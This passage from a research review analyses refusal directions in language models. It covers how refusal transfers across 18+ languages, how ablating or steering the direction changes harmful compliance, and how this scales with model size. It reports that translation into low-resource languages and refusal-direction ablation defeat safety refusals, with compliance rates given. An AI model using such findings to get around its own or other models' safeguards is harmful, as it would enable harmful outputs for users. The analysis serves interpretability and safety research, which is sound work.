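In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tried to locate the failing step in Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They divided 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available. The first tier is English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French; the second is Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese; the third is Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili; and the fourth is Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese.

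They paired each of 385 harmful English prompts with a harmless version of similar length and structure, then machine-translated both. This avoids a weakness of PolyRefuse, whose harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. On the translated prompts, Llama-3.1 8B's compliance rate rose from about 8% in the first tier to over 70% in the third and fourth. The increase was less regular in the other models. Aya Expanse 8B refused more reliably overall but answered 95% of the harmful requests in Swahili.

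For each language and layer, Ifebi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to test whether the activations still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the first three tiers, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. The probes could therefore still detect harm in third-tier languages where the models often failed to refuse. They did worse in the fourth tier, and in Yoruba and Zulu they approached chance in the late layers. Silhouette scores, which the researchers calculated only in the dimensions the probes used, also fell from the third tier onward and were around zero or negative in Guaraní.

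The invented example would produce both a high AUC and a low refusal rate. If harmful prompts in some language project to about 2 and harmless ones to about 0.5, a probe can separate them almost perfectly even though no harmful prompt reaches the 2.5 that triggers refusal. AUC depends only on how prompts rank within a language, not on whether they reach that level.

Ifebi and colleagues also measured this gap. They adjusted the English refusal direction to separate harmful from harmless prompts in all the languages, then measured the distance between the two groups along it. The distance fell from 9.7 in English to an average of 5.3 in the other languages in Qwen2.5 7B, from 6.1 to 3.8 in Aya Expanse 8B, and from 2.8 to 0.75 in Llama-3.1 8B. It was close to zero in the fourth tier and in Swahili. The original English direction would probably separate the groups less well in the other languages,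 because the adjustment rewarded separation outside English. These figures are stronger evidence of a shared direction with a weaker signal than Wang and colleagues' silhouette scores, because they measure separation along one direction.

Another measurement by Ifebi and colleagues seems to conflict with the near-parallel directions that Wang and colleagues found, but it doesn't refute them. Ifebi and colleagues compared the dimensions that the probes used in English with those used in other languages. The angle between them was 40 to 65 degrees in the first tier and 85 to 90 degrees in the fourth. A probe can use any combination of dimensions that separates the prompts, and with 770 prompts and thousands of dimensions, many combinations work. A probe that performs close to chance doesn't have a reliable combination, so we would expect it to be at nearly a right angle to the English one.

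### The assumed threshold

Ifebi and colleagues call the failure in third-tier languages "subthreshold activation", meaning that the harm signal is present but too small to trigger refusal. To classify failures, they assume that a model refuses when the projection onto the refusal direction exceeds 0.95. They use this threshold for every model and layer and give no derivation for it.

A single threshold is hard to justify because the scale of the projections differs between models. A threshold of 0.95 is about a third of the distance between harmful and harmless English prompts in Llama-3.1 8B (2.8) but only a tenth of it in Qwen2.5 7B (9.7). The zero point is also arbitrary, as it is for ablation. The researchers could have estimated a threshold for each model from the English requests it refused and answered, then tested whether it predicted refusals in Turkish or Hindi. Without such a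 check, their classification of most failures as "mixed" (both the harm signal and the refusal signal are weak) gives little evidence about which step fails. The AUC results don't depend on the threshold.

The position of the probes causes a second difficulty. Ifebi and colleagues trained them at the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect refusal. A high AUC there could mean that the harmfulness representation is intact, or that the model has a refusal signal too weak to change its answer. In a separate comparison, Ifebi and colleagues measured harm at the last token of the request and refusal at the last template token. If stronger harm signals led to stronger refusal signals, the two should rise together across languages. They did in Qwen2.5 7B (correlation 0.53), but moved in opposite directions in Llama-3.1 8B (−0.68) and Aya Expanse 8B (−0.79).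 Ifebi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that harm and refusal are decoupled. The negative correlations also mean that a simple chain from recognising harm to refusing doesn't describe two of the three models well.

Ifebi and colleagues did not test their explanation causally, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They leave activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes, to future work. They also suggest adding the shared direction in third-tier languages to see whether refusal recovers, but did not try it. The closest test is from Wang and colleagues, who nearly eliminated compliance in most languages by adding the refusal direction. However, PolyRefuse includes none of the four third-tier languages, where the gap between decoding harm and refusing is clearest.

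### Preference training in twelve European languages

If refusal depends on the same direction in every language, training a model to refuse in English might be enough to make it refuse in the others. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this with RefusEU, a data set of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer of a pair, here the refusal.

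They began with publicly available Llama 8B and 70B models from which others had removed the refusal direction, so they could observe how refusal spreads between languages when training has to restore it. They trained each model on one of four datasets and tested it on 1,400 requests per language. They used automatic judges to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of answers that were harmful. The table gives averages in percent. The six lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

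| Model or training set | Training examples | 8B, all 12 | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, all 12 | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | – | 10.25 | 18.49 | 3.01 | 4.42 |
| Direction removed | – | 59.38 | 58.99 | 67.93 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 3.29 | 5.12 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | 3.85 | 2.89 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.89 | 2.01 | 2.86 |
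| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.52 | 5.98 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

In the 70B model, English training transferred well but unevenly to other languages. It cut the average attack success rate from 67.93% to 5.12% and the English rate to 0.05%, but left rates of 19.80% in Slovenian and 13.54% in Slovak. After training on all 12 languages, those two rates were 1.47% and 0.71%. The 70B model's average score on a multilingual version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 72.97 to 72.73.

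The 8B results suggest the opposite. The paper's text calls training on all 12 languages the safest option for both models, but in the 8B model it produced the highest average attack success rate of the four training sets, and English-only training did better. The language of the replies may explain part of this. After English-only training, the share of replies in the same language as the request fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the 8B model often switched to English, the language in which it had learned to refuse, its low attack success rates would not show that it had learned to refuse in Slovenian. The 70B model nearly always answered in the language of the request.

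The amount of data also complicates the comparison, because the 12-language set is 12 times as large as the English one. Some of its advantage in the 70B model could come from the extra examples, and Krasnodębska and colleagues did not train on an English set of equal size. In the 8B model, they compared single languages using equal amounts of data. Training in English left attack success rates between 0.36% and 6.16% across the 12 languages, whereas training in Latvian left 8.07% in Latvian and 35.00% in English. The training language therefore matters even when the amount of data is the same. On two other benchmarks, which measure toxic text, all the training sets brought the rate below 5% and differed only slightly. The case for multilingual training depends mainly on the 70B model and on test requests that the researchers generated in the same way as the training data.

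A shared direction is compatible with the 70B results because training on English examples mainly teaches a model to produce a refusal signal for English requests. With the invented threshold of 2.5, such training might raise the signal from 0 to 5 for harmful English requests and to 3 for most harmful Slovenian ones, but leave it below 2.5 for about one in five Slovenian requests. Slovenian examples could then strengthen the signal for those remaining requests without creating a separate Slovenian direction. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not extract directions from the retrained models, so the training may instead have produced different directions for different languages. Researchers could test this by extracting a direction from the English-trained 70B model and adding it when the model processes the harmful Slovenian requests it still answers. If the model then refused those requests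 but still answered harmless ones, this would suggest that the signal had only been too weak.

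## Low-resource languages: where transfer weakens

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language that Wang and colleagues tested, so its directions might have transferred poorly for reasons specific to Yoruba. Ivanova repeated the PolyRefuse procedure on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages: Belarusian, a Slavic language close to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language from the Russian republic of Bashkortostan; and Tajik, a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic.

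### How low-resource the languages are

Wang and colleagues concluded that transfer does not depend on resource level. Ivanova compared Polish, Thai and five other languages on a published scale of language-technology resources, from 0 (least) to 5 (most). The last column gives Qwen2.5 14B's compliance rate before any intervention.

| Language | Resource class | First-language speakers | Compliance |
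|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 380 million | 4.9% |
| Polish | 4 | 40 million | – |
| Thai | 3 | 20.7 million | – |
| Belarusian | 3 | 5.1 million | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 47 million | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 1.1 million | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 1 | 8.4 million | 92.0% |

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. In this scheme, Polish is high-resource, one class below English; Thai is medium-resource and Yoruba is low-resource. Successful transfer to Polish and Thai is therefore weak evidence about languages with little data.

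Belarusian is in the same class as Thai, although Ivanova's text ranks it lower. Bashkir and Tajik are therefore the harder tests. Ivanova calls English safety-aligned, Belarusian partially aligned, and the other three languages strongly misaligned. The Belarusian compliance rate is close to the 23.4% that Wang and colleagues measured in Korean for Qwen2.5 7B. Korean directions transferred well, so a Belarusian direction could be expected to transfer well too.

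### The ceiling and the normalised effect

Ivanova's Δ accounts for differences in baseline compliance by dividing the rise in compliance after ablation by the largest rise possible. Baseline compliance in Tajik is 92.0%, so a gain of 7 points would eliminate most of the refusals but look negligible beside a gain of 75 points in Belarusian. The compliance rate after ablation can also mislead on its own, because 92% in Tajik would look like a success even if the ablation did nothing.

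Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.247 to 0.998. Δ is 0.751 / 0.753, or 0.997, so almost no refusals remained.

Ablating the Bashkir direction in Bashkir lowered compliance from 0.879 to 0.722, so the refusal rate rose from 12.1% to 27.8%. Δ is the change in compliance divided by the original refusal rate, which gives −0.157 / 0.121, or about −1.30. Δ cannot exceed 1, but in Bashkir it could fall to −7.3, so negative values can look more dramatic than positive ones.

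A small denominator also magnifies noise. A change of one percentage point, or about six of the 572 test answers, moves Δ by 0.013 in Belarusian, 0.083 in Bashkir and 0.125 in Tajik. When Ivanova ablated the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, compliance was 0.895 (95% confidence interval 0.869 to 0.921). If we treat the baseline as exact, that interval corresponds to a Δ between −0.08 and 0.35, so the ablation may have done nothing or eliminated a third of the refusals.

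The confidence interval for the compliance rate behind the −1.30 (0.684 to 0.761) lies well below the baseline, so noise does not explain the result. Ivanova describes the Bashkir and Tajik directions as having no measurable effect on their own language or on each other, but here ablation more than doubled the rate of apparent refusals. Ablation may have damaged the model's Bashkir, and WildGuard may have counted the confused replies as refusals. Someone who knows Bashkir could check by reading the answers.

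### Whether Bashkir and Tajik directions work anywhere

The table gives compliance after each ablation, in percent, with Δ in brackets. The rates are rounded, so recalculating Δ from them can give slightly different values.

| Source of direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 97.7 (0.81) | 99.1 (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.93) | 95.5 (0.94) | 89.5 (0.13) | 96.5 (0.56) |
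| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.01) | 43.9 (0.25) | 72.2 (−1.30) | 84.6 (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.30) | 71.9 (0.63) | 88.6 (0.06) | 92.0 (0.00) |

Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably change refusal in any target language. In the caption to the figure that maps Δ, Ivanova describes Bashkir and Tajik as sources with "little to no effect on any target".

The Tajik direction's effect in Belarusian contradicts this. Ablating it raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9%, eliminating about 63% of refusals. The confidence interval for the compliance rate (68.2% to 75.5%) corresponds to a Δ between 0.58 and 0.67. Ablating the Tajik direction also eliminated about 30% of refusals in English, and ablating the Bashkir direction eliminated about 25% in Belarusian. All three confidence intervals exclude the baseline.

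A more accurate conclusion is that Bashkir and Tajik are much weaker sources of refusal directions than English and Belarusian, and that Bashkir is the weaker of the two. Ivanova reports no ablations of random directions and no tests of general ability, so some of the lost refusals could come from damage to the model rather than from removing the refusal direction.

The English direction eliminated 81% of Qwen2.5 14B's refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik, and the confidence intervals exclude zero despite the small margins. The model's refusal in these languages therefore depends largely on the English direction, although the directions extracted from them have little effect in English.

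### Adding the English direction

Adding the English refusal direction lowered compliance from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova takes the last two results as a sign that the direction has limited effect in languages the model represents poorly, and calls the effect in Tajik the weakest. Relative to the baseline, however, compliance fell by 53% in both Bashkir and Tajik. It fell by about the same proportion when Wang and colleagues added the English direction to Gemma-2 9B in Yoruba.

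Adding more of the refusal direction might have lowered compliance further in Ivanova's Tajik experiment. Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and, in Qwen2.5 7B, added increasing amounts of a direction taken from ten high-resource languages. Low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones to reach their highest refusal rate. Ivanova did not report how often the model refused harmless requests, so it isn't clear whether the model with the added direction still distinguished harmful Tajik requests from harmless ones.

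### Geometry and behaviour

The silhouette scores for Qwen2.5 14B were 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. Languages with weaker separation generally had higher compliance, with only Bashkir and Tajik out of order. Yoruba fits this pattern, but in Qwen2.5 7B it had the highest score of any non-English language measured. The two models differ in size, and Wang and colleagues measured them at different layers, so either difference could explain the change.

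Cosine similarity is a poorer guide to transfer. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with it and the Bashkir one was almost at a right angle to it (cosine similarity of about −0.01). This fits the Bashkir direction's failure in English. But the Tajik direction, also nearly at a right angle to the English one, still eliminated 30% of English refusals. In Bashkir, the Belarusian direction eliminated only 13% of refusals, even though the similar English direction eliminated 81%.

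Part of the mismatch may arise because ablation acts at every layer, while this comparison uses only one. Ivanova measured the match with English across all layers and found that it peaked at about layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. The model may therefore carry a similar signal at different depths in different languages. To test this, researchers could extract new Bashkir and Tajik directions at those layers and ablate them.

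### Literal and localised prompts in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues looked for the English direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili without intervening on the models. For each language, they computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 16 and the last input token. They then measured how much of the English vector it retained:

retained component = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en)

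A vector identical to the English one would score 100%, and one at a right angle to it would score 0%. The table lists the results for literal translations first, then those for the localised versions.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
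| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

The literal version retained more in ten of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than about three points. Localising the wording therefore made little difference compared with changing the language. Only Swahili in Llama-3.1 8B showed substantial retention, and native speakers also judged Llama's Swahili refusals to be comparatively good.

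The retained component is the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the two vectors' lengths, so a low score can mean that a vector is short or that it points in a different direction. For literal Swahili prompts in Llama-3.1 8B, the cosine similarity was 0.46, and the score implies that the vector is about 59% as long as the English one. The Twi vector in Qwen2.5 7B had nearly the same relative length but a cosine similarity of only 0.14. Most of the loss therefore comes from a change of direction, whereas Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel directions in other languages.

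The choice of harmless prompts could account for some of this change. Oppong and colleagues took the English prompts from a safety data set, the Twi prompts from a set of parallel sentences, and those for the other three languages from general instruction collections. Each vector therefore reflects differences in topic and style as well as harm, and those differences vary between languages. This makes the results weak evidence against a shared representation of harm, although Oppong and colleagues say the results refute a fully universal one.

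Oppong and colleagues also argue that the models understand harmful requests but fail to connect that understanding to refusal. Their clearest example is a Swahili answer from Mistral, which they say shows that the model understood the request and complied. But according to the annotation printed with the example, Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had only a limited understanding of the localised one.

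Aziz and colleagues came closer to a causal test of localised harms using IndoSafety, a collection of harmful requests in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages. Native speakers wrote or edited the prompts, which include harms specific to Indonesia. Always adding the refusal direction from high-resource languages raised refusal rates from 6.0% to 71.5% in Qwen2.5 7B, from 14.9% to 92.7% in Gemma-2 9B and from 16.2% to 62.4% in Llama-3.1 8B. A shared direction can thus make models refuse requests involving local harms that they usually miss, although this test included only harmful requests.

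Adapting a request's content to a local setting may matter more than translating its wording. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, includes scenarios with African institutions and names. These scenarios exposed more safety failures than direct translations of English prompts.

### Why the source directions are weak

Ivanova may have had too few refused prompts to estimate the Bashkir and Tajik directions. The PolyRefuse procedure needs 128 harmful prompts that pass its refusal filter, but Aziz and colleagues list 260 harmful training prompts per language. At Ivanova's baseline refusal rates, about 31 Bashkir and 21 Tajik prompts would remain. These are rough estimates, because the filter checks only the first token of the answer and Ivanova does not say how many prompts passed it. Sample size is probably not the whole explanation, since Tajik had fewer refusals than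 Bashkir but yielded the more effective direction.

Refusals in low-resource languages may also have little to do with harm. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B refused 89.5% of harmful English requests and 0.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its apparent refusals were probably not responses to harm. Averaging activations from such prompts could produce a direction that represents confusion, even with many prompts. Ivanova's baselines cover only harmful requests, so the results for Bashkir and Tajik could have the same problem.

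Other evidence supports poor comprehension as a cause. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of goals in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) identifies comprehension as the main obstacle to models engaging with Yoruba prompts. Poor translations could have a similar effect. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the translations into the three new languages, and was least confident about Bashkir.

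Models still seem to partly understand harmful requests in low-resource languages. A single direction from high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, and well above chance in the rest. As with the silhouette scores, some of this separation may reflect topic or style. Even when a model recognises a harmful request, adding the direction does not always make it refuse. In Amharic, a classifier reading Qwen2.5 7B's activations identified 83.6% of harmful prompts, but the model still did not refuse most of those prompts when the researchers added the direction.

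A separate refusal mechanism in Bashkir and Tajik is the least likely explanation for Ivanova's results. Ablating the English direction removed most of the refusals, which should have survived if they depended on a separate mechanism. But there were only about 69 refusals in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik before the ablation, so a separate mechanism for some kinds of request remains possible.

An experiment on Tajik could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need at least 1,600 harmful requests to obtain 128 refusals at the baseline rate. Native speakers would confirm that each refusal was a response to harm, and the model would restate each request in English to show whether it had understood it. They would then extract one direction from 128 refusals that passed both checks. For comparison, they would extract English directions from random sets of only 21 refused prompts. Finally,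 they would ablate each direction, along with random ones, on new requests in both languages.

| Explanation | English directions from 21 prompts | Tajik direction from 128 confirmed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Too few refused prompts | Weak in both languages | Works in both languages |
| Poor comprehension | Work in both languages | Works in both languages, unlike one from misunderstood requests |
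| Separate mechanism | Work in English but not in Tajik | Works in Tajik but not in English |

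## Model size: whether the direction persists and steering gets harder

Researchers can compare languages within one model, but comparing sizes means changing the model, and with it the number of layers, the scale of the activations and often the training data. Size could also matter in three ways. A small model might have no direction that controls refusal. A large model might have one but keep refusing after ablation. Or ablation might work equally well at both sizes, while adding the same amount of the direction to the activations changes the large model's behaviour less, which is the only one of the three effects that "harder to steer" describes.

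### A usable direction at every size tested

Arditi and colleagues found at least one candidate vector that met their selection criteria for a refusal direction in all 13 models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the layer each chosen vector came from and two first-token refusal scores, one for harmful prompts with the direction removed and one for harmless prompts with it added. A score below zero means the model probably won't open with a refusal token. The last column gives the change in TruthfulQA accuracy with the direction removed, in percentage points.

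| Model | Layer | Harmful, removed | Harmless, added | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | −4.4 | 1.6 | −4.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | −5.4 | 1.1 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | −5.1 | 1.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | −4.2 | 1.9 | −1.4 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | −6.7 | 2.0 | −5.9 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | −11.1 | 1.9 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | −14.4 | 6.7 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | −12.2 | 6.9 | −2.4 |
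| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | −5.3 | 5.9 | −3.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | −4.4 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | −4.6 | 5.2 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | −9.7 | 7.7 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | −7.8 | 0.1 | −2.3 |

The scores can be compared only within a model family, because each family has its own list of refusal tokens. With the direction removed, the score closest to zero is Qwen 72B's −4.2, which corresponds to a refusal-token probability of about 1.4%. Differences between sizes matter little when the probability is already that low.

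Addition gave less consistent results. Llama-3 70B's score, 0.126 before rounding, corresponds to a probability of 53%, compared with over 99.9% for Llama-3 8B. Its vector only just passed the selection test for addition. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama-2 70B scored 5.2. The procedure ranked vectors by the effect of removing them, so another vector in Llama-3 70B might have been better at inducing refusal.

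Only the TruthfulQA column changes steadily with size. In every family, larger models lost less accuracy. If size made no difference, the chance of this order in all five families would be 1 in 1,152, or about 1 in 100 after allowing for six benchmarks and for either upward or downward trends. The pattern is therefore probably real, but it concerns a side effect of ablation and doesn't show that refusal itself depends less on the direction in larger models.

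### How much refusal ablation removes

Arditi and colleagues also tested three model sizes in each of two families, scoring full answers to 159 HarmBench requests. The table gives the percentage of requests to which the ablated model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | No system prompt | Default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9 | 4.4 |
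| Qwen 7B | 74.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2 | 78.0 |

With 159 requests, the margin of error for a difference between two of these rates is up to about 10 points. Without a system prompt, the rate falls by more than that from Llama-2 7B to 13B, but it doesn't fall any further at 70B. Qwen's rates hardly change between 7 and 72 billion parameters. So these rates show no general trend with size.

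The apparently steeper decline for Llama-2 in the right-hand column is weak evidence that the refusal direction itself matters less in larger models. The rates of 6.9% and 4.4% represent only 11 and 7 successes, and they also depend on how well each model follows a written instruction to be safe. With that instruction, an unrelated attack that appends the same optimised string to every request also became less successful as model size increased (20.0%, 8.7% and 5.5%).

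The content of the system prompt doesn't fully explain the difference between Llama-2 and Qwen either. Llama-2's safety prompt had little effect on the ablated Qwen 14B (84.3% with its own prompt, 78.0% with Llama-2's), as was the case for Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues also tried 12 system prompts on both ablated 7B models. Llama-2's rate averaged 30.0% (standard deviation 23.3 points), and Qwen's averaged 76.7% (standard deviation 5.9 points). Comparing small Qwen models with large Llama-2 models could easily make this family difference look like an effect of size.

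Ablation experiments on small models need a random-direction control, because removing any direction can damage these models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), ablating a single difference-in-means direction raised the attack success rate from 20% to 80% in Qwen3 1.7B and from 2% to 51% in Qwen3 4B. But removing random directions also raised it in the 1.7B model, from 22% to 45%, so more than a third of that model's 60-point rise might come from general disruption rather than from losing the refusal direction. In the 8B and 14B models, removing up to 10 random directions left refusal rates unchanged.

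### Dose and response from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured the effect of steering in eight newer models, five of them from the Qwen3.5 family. They appended either a word associated with harm or a neutral word of the same length to each of 96 prompts, and built each direction by averaging the difference in activations over 24 such pairs of words. The direction therefore differs somewhat from the one Arditi and colleagues extracted, but it also controls refusal.

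Zhang and colleagues steered each model by adding or subtracting a multiple of its own average difference in one late layer, at the last two tokens before the answer. They subtracted 1.5 times the difference on prompts with an inserted harm-related word, which had made the models refuse more often, and added 1.5 times the difference on the original prompts. The table gives the effects in percentage points. The increase in refusals caused by the word was measured on an overlapping but not identical set of prompts.

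| Model | Rise caused by the word | Fall after subtraction | Rise after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 38 | 28 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 37 | 27 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 46 | 22 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 49 | 25 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 29 | 11 | 4 |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 18 | 11 | 9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 | 9 | 10 |

In every model, half the dose changed refusal the same way but by less, and random directions of the same length changed it by at most 2 points. A direction that controls refusal therefore exists even at 0.8 billion parameters.

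Adding the direction increased refusal most in the 2B model, and slightly more in the 27B model than in the 9B one, so the effect didn't shrink steadily with size. At 0.8B, subtracting the direction lowered refusal only slightly because the inserted word had added little. Subtraction still removed 92% of that increase, compared with roughly three quarters at 2B and 4B and about half at 9B and 27B. Larger models may resist steering more, or the shared direction may capture less of what a particular word does in them.

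Zhang and colleagues tested more doses in Qwen3.5 4B, using harmless requests that look harmful. The model refused 88.6% of them without intervention. Subtracting half a unit lowered this by 2.9 points and subtracting three units lowered it by 21.5, so six times the dose had about seven times the effect. Adding 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units raised refusal by 2.4, 5.3 and 6.2 points. This effect may have levelled off because refusal could rise by at most 11.4 points. The response is therefore close to proportional over only part of the range.

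The choice of unit matters in comparisons like this one. One unit had a length of 0.90 in the 0.8B model and 42.6 in the 27B model. If researchers had added a vector of length 1 to both, the small model would have received about 1.1 units and the large one about 0.02, so the large model would have looked almost impossible to steer.

### The Llama 2 curve

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) make the most direct claim that refusal becomes harder to steer as models get larger. They gave the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models multiple-choice items, each with a harmful request, one answer that refused and one that complied, and measured how often the models chose the refusal.

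To build a vector for each layer, they took the activation at the last token with the refusing answer, subtracted the activation with the complying answer, and averaged over the items. They then added or subtracted this vector at every token in one layer at a time and recorded the largest effect found in any layer. The effect peaked about 40% of the way through the models. To the three peak values they fitted

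y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions.

| Parameters | 2.4e^(−0.42x) | y |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.127 | 0.21 |
| 13 billion | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| 70 billion | below 0.001 | 0.08 |

The formula has three free constants, and the researchers fitted it to three models. An exponential of this form can pass exactly through any three points that fall and then level off, so the good fit doesn't test a scaling law. A test would require using the curve to predict the effect in a fourth model before measuring it. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, outside the range of the data, the curve gives a y above 1, which is impossible for a change in probability. Above 20 billion it is almost flat, so even if it held, it wouldn't predict that steering will stop working in very large models. The results support only a large drop in the effect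 between 7B and 13B and almost no change between 13B and 70B.

Another difficulty is that steering strength may not be comparable across model sizes. Ali and colleagues scaled each steering vector to the average length of the individual difference vectors, which ties it to the model's own activations and avoids the error of using one fixed length for all models. They also added it just before a normalisation step to keep the size of the residual stream stable. But they don't report scaling it to the size of the activations themselves. A vector of length 5 is 10% as long as an activation of length 50, but only 5% as long as one of length 100. If activations grow faster with model size than the difference vectors do, the same procedure adds a relatively smaller vector in larger models.

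Ali and colleagues suggest instead that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. A vector added 40% of the way through has about 19 layers after it in the 7B model and 48 in the 70B model. They did not test this explanation, but propose increasing the vector or adding it at several layers as next steps.

At all three sizes, steering away from refusal had a clearly larger effect than steering towards it. Ali and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they think pushes the chat models close to maximum refusal and so leaves more room in the other direction. Arithmetic supports this explanation. If a push always changes the log-odds of refusal by 1, a model that already refuses almost every time will change its refusal rate more when pushed away from refusal than when pushed towards it.

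| Refusal before | Pushed towards refusal | Pushed away from refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91.6% | 59.5% |
| 95% | 98.1% | 87.5% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97.3% |

The push is equally strong in every row, but it changes the probability more when it points away from refusal and less in a model that refuses more reliably to begin with. The size trend could arise in the same way if the larger Llama-2 models started closer to 100%. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. The models mostly answered the original prompts, which left more room for refusal to rise, and in all five Qwen3.5 models addition changed refusal more than subtraction did.

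Results for multiple-choice items may also not carry over to written answers. Arditi and colleagues point out that the earlier study behind this method changed refusal in multiple-choice questions but not in long answers. In their own tests on written answers, subtracting the full difference-in-means vector at a single layer suppressed refusal about as well as ablation across models that included Llama-2 70B. So steering at one layer can still have a large effect on a 70B model if the vector is suitable and large enough.

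### Steering and size beyond refusal

For concepts other than refusal, steering does not always get harder as models grow. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 23 concepts in Pythia, a family of models of many sizes. The average effect of steering grew about 3.4 times between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the number of steerable concepts rose from five to nine. Both levelled off from 2.8 billion onward. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models are not necessarily more steerable and that steering is often easier in one direction than in the other.

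Larger models might also correct themselves while writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and counted the answers in which the models explicitly stopped and returned to the question. Llama-3.3 70B did so in 3.8% of cases, and smaller Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models did so less often. Such corrections are too rare to explain a drop from 0.21 to 0.08. They also require a long answer, and a multiple-choice item leaves no room to start again.

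Differences between model families complicate comparisons across sizes. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions had the strongest effect in Llama models, a moderate one in Qwen and the weakest in Gemma. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most of the Qwen3.5 models responded more than the Llama or Gemma model. The order of the families therefore depends on the generation of models or on the method, so researchers can't correct for family differences with a fixed adjustment.

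### A direction that appears only in larger models

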